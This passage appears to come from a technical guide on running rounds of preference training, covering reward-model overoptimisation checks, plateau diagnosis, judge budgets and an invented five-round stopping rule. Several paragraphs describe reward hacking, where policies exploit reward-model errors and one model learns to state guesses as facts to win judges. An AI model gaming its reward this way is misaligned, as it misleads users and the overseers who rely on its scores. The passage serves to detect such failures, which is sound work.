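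The simplest remedy is to choose a version of the model on one set of prompts and report its result on another. Asghari and colleagues did this for their offline policies, choosing among saved versions on 1,000 prompts and measuring the final win rate on 1,000 others. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes a similar choice in each of three rounds, carrying forward the version with the highest win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by a small preference model. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but that version's win rate on the prompts used to choose it is not an estimate of the gain.

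### Splitting the data to catch overoptimisation

Bai and colleagues devised a check that needs no new human judgements. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second to score the policy's answers during training. Both scores should rise together if the policy is learning what people prefer, but the second should fall behind if the policy is exploiting errors that the first model picked up from its half of the data.

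The two reward models, each trained on half the comparisons, gave closely matching scores at first. With reward models of 52 billion parameters, the scores began to separate after about 150,000 training samples, and the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Smaller reward models were less reliable. The team concluded that a reward model becomes easier to exploit as the policy's scores rise. A reward model trained on all the comparisons might stay reliable somewhat longer.

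The check misses every error that the halves share. If judges favour answers with invented links, for example, both reward models learn to favour them too. Suppose the policy's score rises by 3 points on the first model and 2 on the second, but its answers have improved by only 1 point. The gap between the models shows only one of the first model's two points of false gain. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe a more rigorous test, in which crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training. When they ran it on their weekly policies, the crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions. Much of the mismatch arose because the policy's answers had moved away from those in the reward model's data, a weakness that both halves of a random split would have.

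A developer can reduce the errors that the two halves share by splitting the data by judge, by week or by the model that wrote the answers, but two groups of judges who overlook the same flaws would still agree.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

When judges prefer the new model and the old one equally often, the developer should first check whether the test could have missed a gain. If the confidence interval still includes a worthwhile gain, the developer should collect more comparisons on new prompts. Having three people judge each pair also helps, because pairs on which all three agree can show gains that single judgements miss, as they did for CharacterFlywheel's reward models.

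If the interval is narrow, the judges may be unable to see the remaining faults. To find out, the developer can give a few hundred of the same pairs to experts with more time and access to sources. If the experts clearly prefer one model where the ordinary judges split evenly, more comparisons from those judges will not help. The developer can also insert a factual error into copies of correct answers and ask the judges to choose between original and copy. If they pick the original 95% of the time when the error is blatant but 55% when it is subtle, their feedback is no longer useful for errors that subtle.

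The answers may instead be too alike to compare. To test this, the developer replaces one answer in each pair with one from an older policy or a different model. If judges then report fewer near-ties, and a reward model trained on the new pairs produces a better policy, the old pairs were holding back training. Unclear prompts can also hold it back. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sampled several answers to each of 1,500 prompts and found that vague or incomplete prompts lowered the reward model's scores for both the best and the worst answers, leaving few strong answers to learn from.

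A developer can easily test whether the KL penalty is too tight by training two more policies against the same reward model, with the penalty coefficient cut to a half and a quarter, and having people compare them with the current one. If people prefer the looser policies, the penalty was too tight. If those policies only score higher on the reward model, the problem is the reward model. Sometimes a calculation is enough. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by no more than about 0.1 points. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

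Finally, the model may be at its capacity. An expert can pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt and have other judges compare it with a single random answer. If the picked answer wins easily, the model can already write better answers than it usually gives, and training could still make them more common. If even the best of 64 has the same faults, the developer can train a larger model on the same comparisons. A larger model may start out better, so the fair measure is how much each model improves on its own SFT version. Bai and colleagues varied model size in this way, training seven policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters against the same reward model.

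### Other uses of the same money

Another round collects more judgements of the same kind, but the money can be better spent on more accurate judges, even at a much higher price. The number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better falls with the square of the judges' margin over guessing, so judges who are right 65% of the time need 2.8 times as many comparisons as judges who are right 75% of the time. The more accurate judges may also lack some of the shared biases that no number of comparisons would remove. There is less evidence for giving judges an AI assistant. Asghari and colleagues suggest having a person check a model's stated reasons for preferring one answer, but only as future work.

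Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt found in 2025 that correcting the example answers is the better choice when both examples and judges are unreliable. Good answers also help when they are among those being compared. Tsai and colleagues included a GPT-4o answer among the candidates for each prompt, and removing these answers was one of three changes that each lowered the trained model's win rate by 6 to 10 points. A developer whose model is among the strongest would have to pay experts to write such answers.

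Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and revise weak prompts at a cost of only about $0.0026 each, or roughly $83 for one pass over 32,000 prompts. After up to three passes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on the revised prompts had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 18.8%, compared with 11.9% for the original prompts. The benefit was less certain in repeated training. After three rounds with a reward model as the judge, revised prompts raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.7 points but lowered the win rate on another benchmark by 2.7 points.

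AI feedback can replace much of the human judging, but the judging is then less independent. Tsai and colleagues raised a Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% in three rounds with GPT-4o as the judge. With a larger open Llama model as the judge, the gain was 62% as large. The corresponding figure for a Mistral model was 82%. These were single runs, and GPT-4o also judged the final test, so the gains may be overstated and the comparison may favour GPT-4o's own feedback.

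A developer can also divide the labelling between an expensive judge and a group of reward models. *AERO* (2026) describes a method that sends a pair to the judge when the reward models disagree about it, and otherwise uses their label. The reward models' labels train only the policy, so errors in them never feed back into the reward models. The method needs more computation than ordinary online DPO, which took about 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 judgements in the same experiments. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour and 50 cents per human judgement, online DPO would cost about $200 in computation and $96,000 in judgements. For models of that size, almost any saving in judgements would pay for the extra computation.

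Where automatic checks exist, they are the cheapest option per answer, and random mistakes in them seem to do little harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a finding that noise of up to 20% left results within a point of training without noise. But its own experiments show that training amplifies errors shared across many prompts. Two repairs to a checking program removed the same number of errors, yet the resulting models differed in true accuracy by up to 38 points. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the automatic reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the checker's own feedback is not always enough to detect this. Part of any money saved should therefore pay for people to inspect answers that passed.

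### A stopping rule over five rounds

A developer should write the rule before seeing any results. In this invented series, the smallest gain worth paying for is a 52% win rate. Each round, the developer picks one version on separate prompts, then collects 4,900 comparisons with the last accepted model and 2,500 with the SFT model. The rule is:

- Accept the new model if the whole 95% interval against the last accepted model lies above 50%, the win rate against the SFT model has not fallen by more than 2.8 points (two standard errors), and no protected benchmark shows a clear loss of more than three points.
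- Otherwise, keep the last accepted model.
- Stop if the whole interval lies below 52% and the plateau experiments find nothing that another round would fix.

| Round | Win rate against last accepted model (%) | Win rate against SFT model (%) | Largest benchmark loss (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 ± 1.4 | 58.0 | 0.3 | Accept |
| 2 | 54.5 ± 1.4 | 62.1 | 0.8 | Accept |
| 3 | 53.0 ± 1.4 | 58.9 | 0.5 | Return to round 2 |
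| 4 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | 64.0 | 0.4 | Accept |
| 5 | 50.3 ± 1.4 | 64.2 | 0.6 | Keep round 4, diagnose |

The third model would have passed if it had been tested only against its predecessor. But its win rate against the SFT model fell to 58.9%, while the Bradley-Terry formula predicts about 65%. Experts relabel 400 pairs and find that the model now states guesses as facts. Judges reward this when the other answer hedges, but notice it when the other answer is one of the SFT model's plainer ones. The developer restores the second model, along with its matching reference model if the reference changes between rounds. The developer keeps the third model's answers, has better-informed judges compare them again, and adds the new comparisons to the reward model's data.

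Reverting to an earlier version limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause. Asghari and colleagues found that when earlier online methods collapsed during training, reverting to a version from before the collapse gave a worse policy than changing the training rule that caused the collapse. In the invented series, the fourth round succeeds because the developer has corrected the comparisons. A ceiling on the reward model's win rate, like CharacterFlywheel's 65%, could be an extra warning but would not replace the human tests.

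In the fifth round, the interval runs from 48.9% to 51.7%, so any gain is below the two points that would justify the cost. Experts also split evenly on the pairs, looser penalties do not help, and the reward model learns nothing new from pairs with another model's answers. The best of 64 answers contains the same arithmetic errors as a typical one. The developer stops collecting comparisons, deploys the fourth model, and spends the next round's budget on problems whose answers a program can check.

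A round that adds nothing still has a 2.5% chance of passing the test against the last accepted model, and the chance that at least one of five such rounds passes is about 12%. A true 52% gain fails the test one time in five. Checking the results early and stopping as soon as they look significant makes false passes more common. Five evenly spaced checks raise the overall false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, unless the developer sets a stricter threshold for each check in advance.
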